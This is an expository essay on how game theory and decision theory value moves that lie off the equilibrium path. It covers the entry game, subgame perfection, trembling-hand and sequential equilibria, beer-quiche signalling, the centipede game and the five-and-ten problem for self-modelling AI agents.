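# Payoffs off the equilibrium path, and whether an agent can reason about departing from its own policy

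## What lies off the equilibrium path, and why certainty about oneself raises a problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. Its basic test of a plan is whether anyone could gain by abandoning it. To apply the test, a theorist has to work out what a party would get from moves that the plan rules out. These payoffs are said to lie off the equilibrium path. Nobody receives them if everyone follows the plan, but they often determine whether the plan passes the test.

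An outside analyst can do this sum by reading numbers off a diagram. The player, however, has to evaluate moves that it will not make, and it may already be certain that it will not make them. Ordinary probability theory does not define what to expect given an event of probability zero. Game theorists, philosophers and, more recently, researchers on artificial agents have disagreed about whether an agent with this certainty can still reason about departing from its own policy.

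### The entry game

One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, is considering whether to come in. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market. In *Extensive games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), a price war is the worst outcome for both firms, sharing is the best for the entrant, and the incumbent most prefers that the entrant stay out.

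Payoffs express such rankings as numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes a player likes better. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, each gets −1 if the incumbent fights and 1 if the incumbent accommodates. Levin's (2002) lecture notes, *Extensive Form Games*, use the same game but give the entrant 1 in a fight. That must be a slip, since the equilibria Levin lists require −1.

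The two firms are the players. In a game tree, each branching point is a moment when some player chooses, each branch is a move, and the payoffs appear where the game ends. Here the entrant moves first. "Out" ends the game, while "in" leads to a point where the incumbent picks "fight" or "accommodate". In other games a player may have to move without knowing exactly where it is in the tree, and theorists then group the positions it cannot tell apart into one information set. In the entry game the incumbent sees the entry before it replies, so every information set holds a single position.

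A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation it could face. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, stresses that this includes situations the strategy itself keeps the player from reaching, and concedes that the everyday word "strategy" suggests less than this. The incumbent therefore has a strategy, "fight if entry occurs" or "accommodate if entry occurs", even when the entrant stays out and the incumbent never moves. Researchers on AI agents usually call a strategy a policy.

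Each pair of strategies yields a pair of payoffs, the entrant's first:

| | Incumbent: fight if entry occurs | Incumbent: accommodate if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Entrant: stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by a unilateral deviation. A unilateral deviation is a change in one player's strategy while the strategies of all the others stay fixed. In symbols, the strategies $s^*$ form an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $r_i$,

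$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \geq u_i(r_i, s_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff of player $i$ and $s_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of everyone else.

Two cells of the table are pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In "enter, accommodate", the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. In "stay out, fight", the entrant would drop from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do. The other two cells fail because the entrant would rather stay out if the incumbent fights and enter if it accommodates. Levin also lists mixed equilibria, in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight with some probability $\alpha$ of at least one half. Entering would then bring the entrant $-\alpha + (1-\alpha) = 1 - 2\alpha$ on average, which is no better than the 0 it gets by staying out.

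Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes an equilibrium from its path. The equilibrium is the whole set of strategies, including replies to deviations that never occur, while the path is only the route that play follows through the game tree. In "stay out, fight", the path is just "stay out", and "fight" lies off it.

Yet the entrant stays out only because of the fight that would follow entry. If its payoff from the fight were one half instead of −1, it would gain by entering and the equilibrium would no longer hold, even though nobody receives or observes the −1 in the original equilibrium.

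The incumbent's own −1 has no such influence. A fight would hurt the incumbent, which would do better to accommodate an entrant that had actually arrived. This doesn't affect whether Nash's condition is met, because the incumbent gets 2 under either plan when the entrant stays out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes Nash equilibrium as "insensitive to what happens off the path of play". The Nash test does, however, depend on the payoff that a deviator would get. It doesn't require that the replies to the deviation make sense for the players who would have to carry them out. Subgame perfection, a later and stricter condition, adds that requirement.

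### Three questions about a deviation

The question "What would happen if I deviated?" can mean at least three different things, and an agent may be able to answer it in one sense but not in another.

An entrant mostly wants to know what the others would do. In the table, the answer is stipulated as "fight", but a real entrant needs some basis for its belief, and Osborne points out that experience may never provide one. Players who regularly see what the others do correct their wrong beliefs about them. An entrant that always stays out never sees the incumbent's reply, so it could go on wrongly believing forever that entry would start a price war. Osborne addresses this by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes or experiment, so that each eventually sees how the others respond everywhere in the tree.

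A player may also need to know what it would do after its own deviation, as a small game from Osborne shows. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives it 2 and player 2 nothing. If player 1 goes on, player 2 can stop, with 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, or hand the move back. Player 1 then chooses between an outcome worth 1 to itself and 2 to player 2, and another worth 0 to both. If player 1 would pick the outcome worth 1, player 2 will hand the move back to get 2, so going on gives player 1 only 1 and it should stop at the start. If player 1 would pick the outcome worth 0, against its own interest, player 2 will stop and take 1, so going on gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and it should go on. The right first move therefore depends on what player 1 would do at a point it can't reach if it stops.

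Osborne interprets that unused part of the strategy in two ways. It may be player 1's plan in case of a slip: "I intend to stop, but if I go on by mistake, then I will do this." Or it may be player 1's belief about what player 2 would expect player 1 to do. These are different, because a player can be sure of its own plan after a slip and have no idea how someone who had just watched the slip would interpret it.

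The remaining question is what would be true if an agent's whole policy were different. Once entry has happened, fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives it 1, so fighting is a mistake. But suppose the entrant can learn the incumbent's policy before deciding whether to enter. A policy of fighting then keeps the entrant out and gives the incumbent 2, while a policy of accommodating gives it 1. The two comparisons favor opposite choices. The standard game excludes the second because the incumbent cannot bind itself in advance and is free to choose when its turn comes. Rasmusen notes that an incumbent that could bind itself to fight would never have to do so.

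A difference of this kind can arise with no opponent at all. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies agents that may face the same decision more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart. ("CDT" is causal decision theory, on which an agent should choose by what its act would bring about.) The paper defines the value of a single act $a$, for an agent that follows policy $\pi_0$ on all other occasions, as

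$$\sum_{s,\,s'} q(s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

to put its formula in a shorter notation. Here $s$ runs over the situations in which the agent might now be, and $q(s)$ is how probable each of them is under its present policy. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that act $a$ leads from there to situation $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the expected payoff of carrying on from $s'$ with the old policy. Evaluating a different policy $\pi$ means computing $\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi]$, in which the behaviour changes on every occasion at once.

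Suppose such an agent chooses between A and B twice. It gets 10 for choosing B both times, 5 for choosing A both times, and nothing for one of each. Its policy is to choose A. Switching to B only once would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0, so each act of choosing A looks right, even though changing the policy to B would raise the payoff to 10. A small change of policy would also lower the payoff. If the agent chose B with probability $p$ each time, its expected payoff would be $10p^2 + 5(1-p)^2$, which at $p = 0.1$ is 4.15. This fits a general result in the paper. Under one of its rules for how an agent should divide its belief among the occasions, a policy passes the single-act test exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the expected payoff. A policy can therefore pass the test even when a quite different policy would do better.

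### What "if I did a" can mean

All three questions contain the words "if I did", which have more than one meaning. An agent that wants to choose the best act has to compare the acts available to it. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the agent does this by calculating the expected payoff of each act. Since it will perform only one, the other calculations concern the consequences of acts it never takes. The paper argues that this is actual counterfactual reasoning, not just an analogue of it, because the agent is reasoning about what would happen if something that is not the case were the case.

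An undecided agent can consider each of its options without difficulty, but a problem arises once it is certain what it will do. It can become certain through legitimate reasoning. The *Game Theory* chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that if the payoffs and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, and the game has a unique solution, then each player knows that the others will play their parts in it. A player can learn its own part by the same reasoning. An artificial agent might learn its part more directly, from its own program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that an agent which treats itself as just another part of its environment can come to know its own behaviour, and then has trouble working out what would happen if it behaved differently.

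In the paper's example, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Suppose it is certain, for whatever reason, that it will take the five. Its act probability for the ten, meaning the probability it assigns to taking the ten, is then zero. If asked what the agent would get by taking the ten, a bystander would say ten dollars. The agent's own answer would depend on how it interprets the question.

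It may read "if" as a conditional expectation. In plain words, it then asks how much money it gets, on average, in those of the possibilities still open to it in which it takes the ten. The formula for an act $a$ and payoff $U$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \frac{\sum_u u \cdot P(U = u \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}.$$

When $P(a) = 0$, there are no such possibilities to average over. Every term in the numerator is zero and so is the denominator, so the expectation is undefined and the agent cannot compare it with five dollars. This is the zero-probability problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that good information makes the problem worse, because a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives probability zero to every act the agent will not take. Conditioning on those acts then cannot identify the best one. According to *Embedded Agency*, further learning or thinking does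 not solve this problem.

A natural remedy is to forbid certainty, as *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) does by assumption. In the paper, Emma has to evaluate the decisions open to Dan. If she were sure what he will do, the expected reward of his alternatives would be ill-defined. The paper therefore considers only reasoners who give every possible decision some positive probability, on the ground that Emma may know exactly what Dan was like seconds ago and still not be sure what he is about to do. This seems to work in the case of the banknotes. If the probability of taking the ten is one in a thousand, and taking it is certain to yield ten dollars, the formula gives 0.01 / 0.001 = 10.

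But the answer now depends on what happens in the one case in a thousand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* imagines an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. If the rays also do eight dollars' worth of damage, the agent averages two dollars in the cases where it takes the ten, so the five looks better. The fraction has a value again, but it measures how the agent fares when struck by cosmic rays, which is not what the agent wanted to know about the ten-dollar bill.

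A second reading comes from elementary logic, where the material conditional "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since the agent does not take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" is true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get nothing". When the agent does not do $a$, "if I do $a$, I get $x$" is true for every payoff $x$, so true sentences of this form cannot rank the acts. An agent that relied on "if I take the ten, I get nothing" would have an apparent reason to take the five, and taking the five would make the sentence true. Agents that prove theorems about their own source code can make this kind of mistake, which is known as the five-and-ten problem and involves Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

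The bystander's answer rests on a third reading, which treats the payoff as a function, $u(a, \text{others' strategies})$. For "take the ten", its value is ten dollars. The function has a value for each act whether or not the agent ever takes it, and the probability of the act is not one of its inputs. Nash's condition uses this reading. In the equilibrium "stay out, fight", the entrant enters with probability zero, so its expected payoff conditional on entering is 0/0, and the material conditional "if I enter, I get 100" is vacuously true. Nash's condition instead compares $u(\text{enter}, \text{fight}) = -1$ with the payoff from staying out. The function has a value for entering because a strategy must cover even situations nobody reaches, so the incumbent's strategy includes a reply to an entry that never happens.

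In a game, the rules supply the payoff function, and the definition of a unilateral deviation keeps the other players' strategies fixed while one player's move varies. An agent outside a textbook may have to build the function from what it knows, which may include its own future choice. It may also face others who have read its policy, or who would treat an unexpected move as evidence about what kind of agent it is. The assumption that everyone else stays fixed is then a substantive claim that could be false. Most of the later disputes are about which of the three readings an agent may use, and what justifies its use of a payoff function that it wasn't given.

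## 1950 to 1987: how game theorists learned to compute payoffs off the path

Nash's papers of 1950 and 1951 gave game theorists the test by unilateral deviation, which puts no condition on what players plan for positions that play never reaches. *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) shows that the test would pick out the same outcomes even if each strategy left out the moves at positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out.

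In one of their games, two people have two identical objects to share. Player 1 proposes a division and player 2 accepts or refuses, and after a refusal neither gets anything. Nine pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. Player 1 gets both objects in four of them, player 2 gets both in one, they split evenly in two, and nobody gets anything in the other two. In the equilibrium where player 2 gets both objects, player 2 plans to refuse every other proposal. Planning to refuse an even split doesn't lower player 2's payoff as long as player 1 never offers one, but carrying out the plan would leave player 2 with nothing instead of one object.

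### Solving the game from its end

In a 1965 article on oligopoly, the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition, now called subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of the game from some position onwards, provided that every player who moves there or later can always tell positions inside it from positions outside it. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

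In a finite game whose players see every earlier move, a theorist can find subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction. The theorist starts with the last decisions, picks the best move at each, replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs, and repeats until reaching the start of the game. In the entry game, the incumbent decides last and does better to accommodate, so the payoffs 1, 1 replace its decision. The entrant then gets 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. "Enter, accommodate" is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium. This rules out "stay out, fight" and the mixed equilibria in which the incumbent would fight with a probability of at least one half, because after entry any chance of a fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff.

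Two of the nine equilibria in the sharing game meet the stricter condition. In both, player 2 accepts any proposal that gives it an object. They differ only in how player 2 responds to an offer of nothing, since it gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses. If it would accept, player 1 takes both objects, and if it would refuse, player 1 proposes an even split. Osborne and Rubinstein justify the condition on the grounds that players cannot bind themselves in advance.

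Comparing a strategy with every alternative in every subgame takes many comparisons, because a player with two moves at each of ten positions has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strategies. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the work to ten comparisons. Under this principle, strategies in a game of finite length are subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain, at any position, by changing its move there and then returning to its original strategy.

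To prove this, suppose that a player could gain in some subgame by changing more than one move. Among all the changes of strategy that bring a gain there, take one that alters the fewest moves, and consider the last position where it alters a move. From that position onwards, it differs from the original strategy only in that move. If this single change brought no gain, the player could undo it and still have a profitable change with fewer altered moves, which contradicts the choice. So the single change does bring a gain, and a search through single changes will find it.

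The argument requires that the player can choose separately at each position. The agent that chooses between A and B twice, without knowing which occasion it is on, passed the one-shot test with "always A", although choosing B both times would have given a higher payoff. If that agent could see its first choice when making its second, the test would reveal the mistake. After a first B, choosing B again yields 10 and choosing A yields nothing, so the plan to choose A there fails the test, even though an agent that always chooses A never reaches that position. An agent that cannot tell the occasions apart cannot choose a separate action for that position, so the test has nothing to check there.

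The principle can also fail in games without a last move. Suppose a lone player gets 1 if it continues forever and 0 if it ever stops. If its strategy is to stop at every opportunity, it gains nothing by continuing once and then stopping, but it would gain 1 by never stopping. Discounting prevents this failure when the payoffs in each round stay within fixed limits. Distant rounds then add almost nothing to the total, so a profitable change of strategy stays profitable even if the player returns to the original strategy after some finite number of rounds, and the proof applies to this shorter change.

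### A punishment that nobody carries out

Repeated games are the standard case in which discounted future payoffs matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mailath (2023), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, describes the game as a partnership in which effort costs a partner 4 and produces 6 for the two to share equally. Each partner therefore does better by shirking, whatever the other does. If the game is played only once, both players defect.

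Now let the players meet again and again, without a last round, and let $d$ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round it has to wait. Both follow the same strategy: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect for ever. A player who sticks to this gets 3 in every round, which is worth $3/(1-d)$ in total. A player who defects gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, because the other player will defect from then on and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. Cooperation therefore holds if

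$$\frac{3}{1-d} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

Multiplying by $1-d$ gives $3 \geq 5 - 4d$, so $d$ must be at least 1/2. At $d = 0.6$, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At $d = 0.4$, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down.

Subgame perfection also requires the players to be willing to punish. After a defection, a player who cooperates for one round and then returns to the strategy gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later, so it prefers to keep defecting. By the one-shot deviation principle, these two comparisons, one before a defection and one after, are enough to establish subgame perfection, even though the game has infinitely many strategies.

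Neither player ever receives the punishment payoff of 1 in equilibrium, but increasing it to 2 raises the threshold for $d$ from one half to two thirds. The threshold is the immediate gain from defecting, 5 − 3, divided by the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the punishment payoff, originally 5 − 1. In Mailath's partnership, where each player gets 3 for shirking alone, 2 for joint effort and 0 for joint shirking, the threshold is one third.

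All of this assumes that a defector knows what will follow its defection. It can know this because the strategies specify what follows and both players can see every past move. When players cannot see everything, they can no longer work out what follows from the strategies alone.

### Beliefs about an event of probability zero

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) contains a small game with this difficulty. Player 1 can opt out, go left or go right. Unless player 1 opts out, player 2 then chooses left or right without seeing which way player 1 went. Player 2 gets 1 for matching player 1's direction and 0 for failing to match it. Player 1 gets 2 if player 2 chooses left and 0 if player 2 chooses right, whichever way player 1 went. Suppose player 1 gets 1 for opting out.

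Suppose player 1 opts out and player 2 would reply right. Nash's condition holds, since player 1 would get 0 by coming in. Whether replying right is sensible depends on what player 2 would believe if it had to move. If it puts probability $p$ on player 1 having chosen left, replying left is worth $p$ and replying right is worth $1-p$, so right is a best reply only if $p$ is at most one half. With a higher $p$, player 2 would reply left, and player 1 should come in and get 2.

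Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, would compute $p$ by dividing the probability that player 1 went left by the probability that player 1 came in, but both are zero. This is the same zero-probability problem as in the choice between the banknotes, except that here the impossible act is someone else's. Subgame perfection does not help, because player 2 cannot tell which of two positions it is at, so its decision does not start a subgame.

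One solution is to let players believe anything in such a position and require only that their moves be best given those beliefs. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls the result weak sequential equilibrium. It excludes strictly dominated choices, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do, but it allows equilibria that are not subgame perfect, because an arbitrary belief can contradict the strategies themselves. For example, an entrant might, after coming in, build a large or a small plant out of the incumbent's sight. The entrant's strategy may be to build a small one while the incumbent expects a large one and plans its reply accordingly. As long as the entrant stays out, Bayes' rule does not rule out this mismatch.

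### Trembling hands

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten conceded that his 1965 condition left difficulties in the unreached parts of a game. He called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and gave the name "perfect" to a new one.

The new idea is that players' hands tremble, meaning that they make every unintended move available to them with some small probability, so play can reach every position. In *Lecture 4*, Weibull (2015) describes this as rationality reached as the limit of bounded rationality, with players who know that they sometimes slip. Strategies $\sigma$ are trembling-hand perfect if at least one sequence of strategies $\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \ldots$ converges to $\sigma$, gives every move positive probability at every step $k$, and makes each player's $\sigma_i$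 a best reply to the others' trembling strategies $\sigma^k_{-i}$ at every step.

If the players in the entry game plan "stay out, fight" but the entrant comes in by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, the plan to fight is worth $-\varepsilon + 2(1-\varepsilon) = 2 - 3\varepsilon$ to the incumbent, and the plan to accommodate is worth $\varepsilon + 2(1-\varepsilon) = 2 - \varepsilon$. Accommodating is better by $2\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive. In Nash's test $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the two plans tie.

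Allowing for the mistakes of others is not always enough, as another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games shows. Player 1 can stop at once, with 1 for each player. If player 1 continues, player 2 can end the game with 0 for player 1 and 2 for itself, or hand the move back. Player 1 then chooses between 2 for itself and 0 for player 2, or 3 for both. Backward induction leads to 3 for both, but there is also a bad equilibrium in which player 1 stops and would take the 2 at the last move, while player 2 would end the game. Player 2 hands the move back only by a rare mistake, so player 1 does best to stop. Once player 1 stops, its plan for the last move doesn't affect its payoff. Player 2 is right to end the game if player 1, in the rare case where it continues, usually still plans to take the 2. The bad equilibrium survives because player 1 allows for player 2's mistakes but not for its own.

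Selten's remedy was to split each player into agents, one for each information set, who share the player's payoffs but tremble independently. The agent in charge of player 1's last move treats the agent in charge of the first as a separate player who may go on by mistake. Its own move therefore has a small chance of being reached, and it chooses a payoff of 3 over 2. Player 2 will then pass the move back to player 1, so player 1's first agent goes on. A player that is certain of stopping can thus work out what it would do if it went on by treating its later self as another party with known interests. Selten proves that, under this definition, every finite game whose players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

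The remedy has the odd side effect that a player may give up a choice because it might make a mistake itself. Suppose player 1 can make a choice or leave it to player 2, and whoever chooses can get 1 for both or 0 for both. Player 1 can guarantee 1 by keeping the choice and choosing correctly, so leaving it to player 2 is weakly dominated, meaning that it can never give player 1 more and may give it less. But if player 1 would later make a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and player 2 with probability only $\varepsilon^2$, keeping the choice is worth $1 - \varepsilon$ and leaving it is worth $1 - \varepsilon^2$. Leaving it to player 2 is then part of a perfect equilibrium. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, start from the discrepancy that perfection excludes weakly dominated strategies of this sort when theorists write the game as a table of strategies,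 but not when they apply it to the tree. Quasi-perfect equilibrium excludes them in the tree too, because each player allows for the future mistakes of others but not for its own.

### Sequential equilibrium and Selten's horse

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, put the beliefs themselves into the solution. Their object is an assessment, a pair made up of strategies $\beta$ and beliefs $\mu$, where $\mu$ gives, for each information set, the probability of each position in it. The assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions. Sequential rationality means that at every information set, on or off the path, the player's strategy for the rest of the game is a best reply to the others' strategies, given its belief about where it is. Consistency means that the beliefs are limits of Bayes' rule under trembles. There must be a sequence of strategies $\beta^n$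 that converges to $\beta$ and gives every move positive probability, such that for every position $h$ in an information set $I$

$$\mu(h) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{P_{\beta^n}(h)}{P_{\beta^n}(I)}.$$

Numerator and denominator may both shrink to zero while their ratio settles at a definite value. A game known as Selten's horse, after the shape of its tree, has only three players and is small enough to compute. Player 1 goes across or down. If player 1 goes across, player 2 goes across or down. If both go across, the game ends with 1 for everyone. If either goes down, player 3 chooses left or right, without knowing which of them it was. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are then:

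| | Player 3: left | Player 3: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 went down** | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Player 2 went down** | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In one family of Nash equilibria, players 1 and 2 both go across, so player 3 never gets to move. Player 3's strategy is to go right with probability at least 3/4. If it did get to move, and assigned probability $p$ to player 1 having gone down, its expected payoff would be $2p$ from going left and $1-p$ from going right. Right is therefore a best reply if $p$ is at most 1/3, and player 3 is willing to randomise only if $p$ is exactly 1/3.

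Now let player 1 slip down with probability $\varepsilon$, and let player 2 slip down with probability $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ when it has the move. Bayes' rule gives

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{3\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

This holds for every $\varepsilon$ and therefore in the limit, where player 3 moves with probability zero. The belief is consistent and the strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium.

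The result holds only for some trembles. If both players slipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$, $p$ would approach 1/2, player 3 would go left, and player 2 would go down to get 4. Consistency requires only that some trembles yield the belief, and in this game suitable trembles yield any $p$ from 0 to 1.

Sequential rationality also excludes another family of Nash equilibria, in which player 1 goes down, player 3 goes left, and player 2 would usually go across. If player 2 had the move, it would get 4 by going down and 1 by going across, so going across is not sequentially rational. Subgame perfection excludes no Nash equilibria here, because the tree's only subgame is the whole game.

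Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975) and sequential equilibrium (1982) mostly agree. The strategies of every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium are also the strategies of some sequential equilibrium, and in almost every game, the strategies of almost every sequential equilibrium are trembling-hand perfect. The economist Bonanno calls sequential equilibrium the most widely used solution concept in economics for games in tree form. But Osborne and Rubinstein find its consistency condition opaque, and they cite Kreps's own later remark that "a lot of bodies are buried in this definition".

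Milchtaich objects to the freedom in choosing beliefs and proposes an "agnostic" version of sequential equilibrium, which accepts strategies only if they form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief. Such strategies may not exist. In Milchtaich's left-right game, neither of player 2's replies is best under every belief, so there are no such strategies even if opting out is worth more than 2 to player 1, who then opts out whatever player 2 would do.

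### What a tremble leaves unchanged

For a player that is certain of its own strategy, the expected payoff conditional on any other move is 0/0. If the player slips into a move $a$ with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else, the fraction becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[U \mid a] = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot u(a, \sigma^{\varepsilon}_{-i})}{\varepsilon} = u(a, \sigma^{\varepsilon}_{-i}).$$

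The $\varepsilon$ cancels, so as the trembles vanish, the value of $a$ approaches $u(a, \sigma_{-i})$, the number in Nash's test, even though the player becomes certain of its strategy again. In the limit, the conditional reading of "if I did $a$" therefore gives the same value as the reading that treats the payoff as a function.

In the cosmic ray example, whatever made the agent take the ten-dollar bill also did damage, which lowered the payoff conditional on taking it. Selten excluded such cases by assuming that a tremble changes the move and nothing else that affects the payoff.

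The slip also has to carry no news about other players. Osborne and Rubinstein show what this rules out with a game they credit to Pierpaolo Battigalli. Player 1 goes left or right. Player 2, without seeing this, stops or continues, and if it continues player 3 goes left or right, also without knowing what player 1 did. According to the strategies under test, player 1 goes right and player 2 stops. If player 3 has to move after all, it knows that player 2 has deviated. Should it suspect player 1 as well? With slips of probability $\varepsilon$ for player 1 and $\delta$ for player 2, the probability that player 1 went left is

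$$\frac{\varepsilon\delta}{\varepsilon\delta + (1-\varepsilon)\delta} = \varepsilon,$$

which goes to zero. Player 2's deviation cancels out. Player 3 must go on trusting player 1, its best move is then left, and that gives player 2 a payoff of 2 for continuing against 1 for stopping. The strategies fail. If player 3 instead took one deviation as a sign of another, it would go right, player 2 would get nothing by continuing, and stopping would make sense.

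The same independence applies to a single player's successive moves. In a game that Osborne and Rubinstein take from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, player 1 can take a payoff of 3 for each player, or choose between two risky options that player 2 cannot tell apart. The bad option always gives player 1 nothing, and the good one gives it 1 or 5, depending on player 2's reply. If the tree shows all three options as a single choice, there is a sequential equilibrium in which player 1 takes the 3, because player 2 would attribute any departure to a slip into the bad option and would give the reply that makes the good one worth only 1. In a second version of the tree, player 1 first decides whether to take the 3 and, if not, chooses between the risky options. Even if player 1 slips at the first step, it will choose sensibly at the next, so player 2 has to assume the good option, and player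 1 gets 5. Both trees have the same available outcomes, but only the second has a separate later move to which player 2 can apply the assumption that mistakes are independent.

Milchtaich points out that sequential rationality assumes no further deviations will follow, which is not always compatible with the beliefs that a sequential equilibrium allows. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, corrected a claim by Kreps and Wilson that every consistent belief fits some alternative set of strategies the players might have been following. Suppose two players are both supposed to go right, and a third gets the move if at least one of them goes left. Small, equal trembles lead the third player to believe that exactly one of the two slipped, with even odds as to which. No pair of independent strategies yields this belief, because if each player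 goes left with positive probability, both will sometimes go left together.

After one slip, it may be reasonable to expect normal play to resume. That expectation is harder to justify in the centipede game, where a player may have to explain a whole series of departures. Experiments can test whether people's mistakes predict further mistakes.

### Beer, quiche and the unexpected message

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps added a restriction that draws on the players' motives. Their best-known example is a signalling game, in which one player knows something about itself and the other sees only the first player's actions. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 sees the choice and decides whether to fight. Player 1 gets 2 if there is no fight, plus 1 for having the breakfast it prefers, which is beer if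 strong and quiche if weak. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing.

In one sequential equilibrium both types have quiche. Quiche then reveals nothing, and player 2 does not fight, since its opponent is probably strong. Player 2 would fight if it saw beer, which is a best reply only if it believes that a beer drinker is weak with probability at least one half. Suppose the weak type has beer by mistake with probability $w$ and the strong type with probability $s$. By Bayes' rule, a beer drinker is then weak with probability $0.1w/(0.1w + 0.9s)$, which is at least one half whenever $w \geq 9s$. Consistency allows such trembles, although it is odd that the type that dislikes beer should have it by mistake more often.

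Cho and Kreps's restriction, the intuitive criterion, excludes this equilibrium. For an unexpected message $m$, strike out every type $t$ whose equilibrium payoff $u^*(t)$ is more than it could hope to get from $m$:

$$u^*(t) > \max_{r} u(t, m, r),$$

where $r$ runs over the replies that would be best for player 2 under some belief. Player 2 may then assign positive probability only to the types that remain. If one of these would be sure to gain by sending $m$, given that player 2 reasons in this way, the equilibrium fails.

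In the quiche equilibrium, the weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2 by switching to beer. The strong type gets 2 and could get 3. So player 2 should conclude that a beer drinker is strong and should not fight. The strong type will then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails the test. The equilibrium in which both types have beer, and player 2 fights anyone who has quiche, passes the test. The strong type already gets 3 there and cannot gain from quiche, so player 2 may take a quiche eater to be weak and fight. The weak type therefore does better to stay with beer.

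Under the intuitive criterion, a deviation is a deliberate message from a player with a reason to send it, rather than an accident, as it is with trembles. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this is always the right inference. Beer can be a reasonable choice for the weak type, since beer without a fight is worth 2 and quiche with one is worth only 1. It is a bad choice only compared with the 3 that the weak type gets if everyone follows the quiche equilibrium, and a player who has just had beer is evidently not following it. Player 2 might equally decide that its opponent is irrational or has misunderstood the game. Rothe, in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, builds an equilibrium concept in which a deviation from rational play counts as evidence of irrationality and leaves the other players with no settled probabilities for what the deviator will do next.

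## 1981 to 2013: what a deviation would reveal about the player who made it

Trembles treat a deviation as an accident from which nobody learns anything about the player. In 1981 the economist Robert Rosenthal described a game in which this is hard to believe. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns, and whoever has the move can stop the game or go on. Game theorists call it the centipede game, after the row of legs in the drawing of its tree. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives payoffs for any number of moves. With six moves they are:

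| | Ann stops at move 1 | Bob stops at move 2 | Ann stops at move 3 | Bob stops at move 4 | Ann stops at move 5 | Bob stops at move 6 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann gets** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| **Bob gets** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

At move 6 Bob gets 8 by stopping and 7 by going on, so he stops. At move 5 Ann therefore gets 6 by stopping and 5 by going on, so she stops too. The same comparison repeats back to move 1, so Ann stops at once. She gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although they would have got 8 and 7 if neither had stopped.

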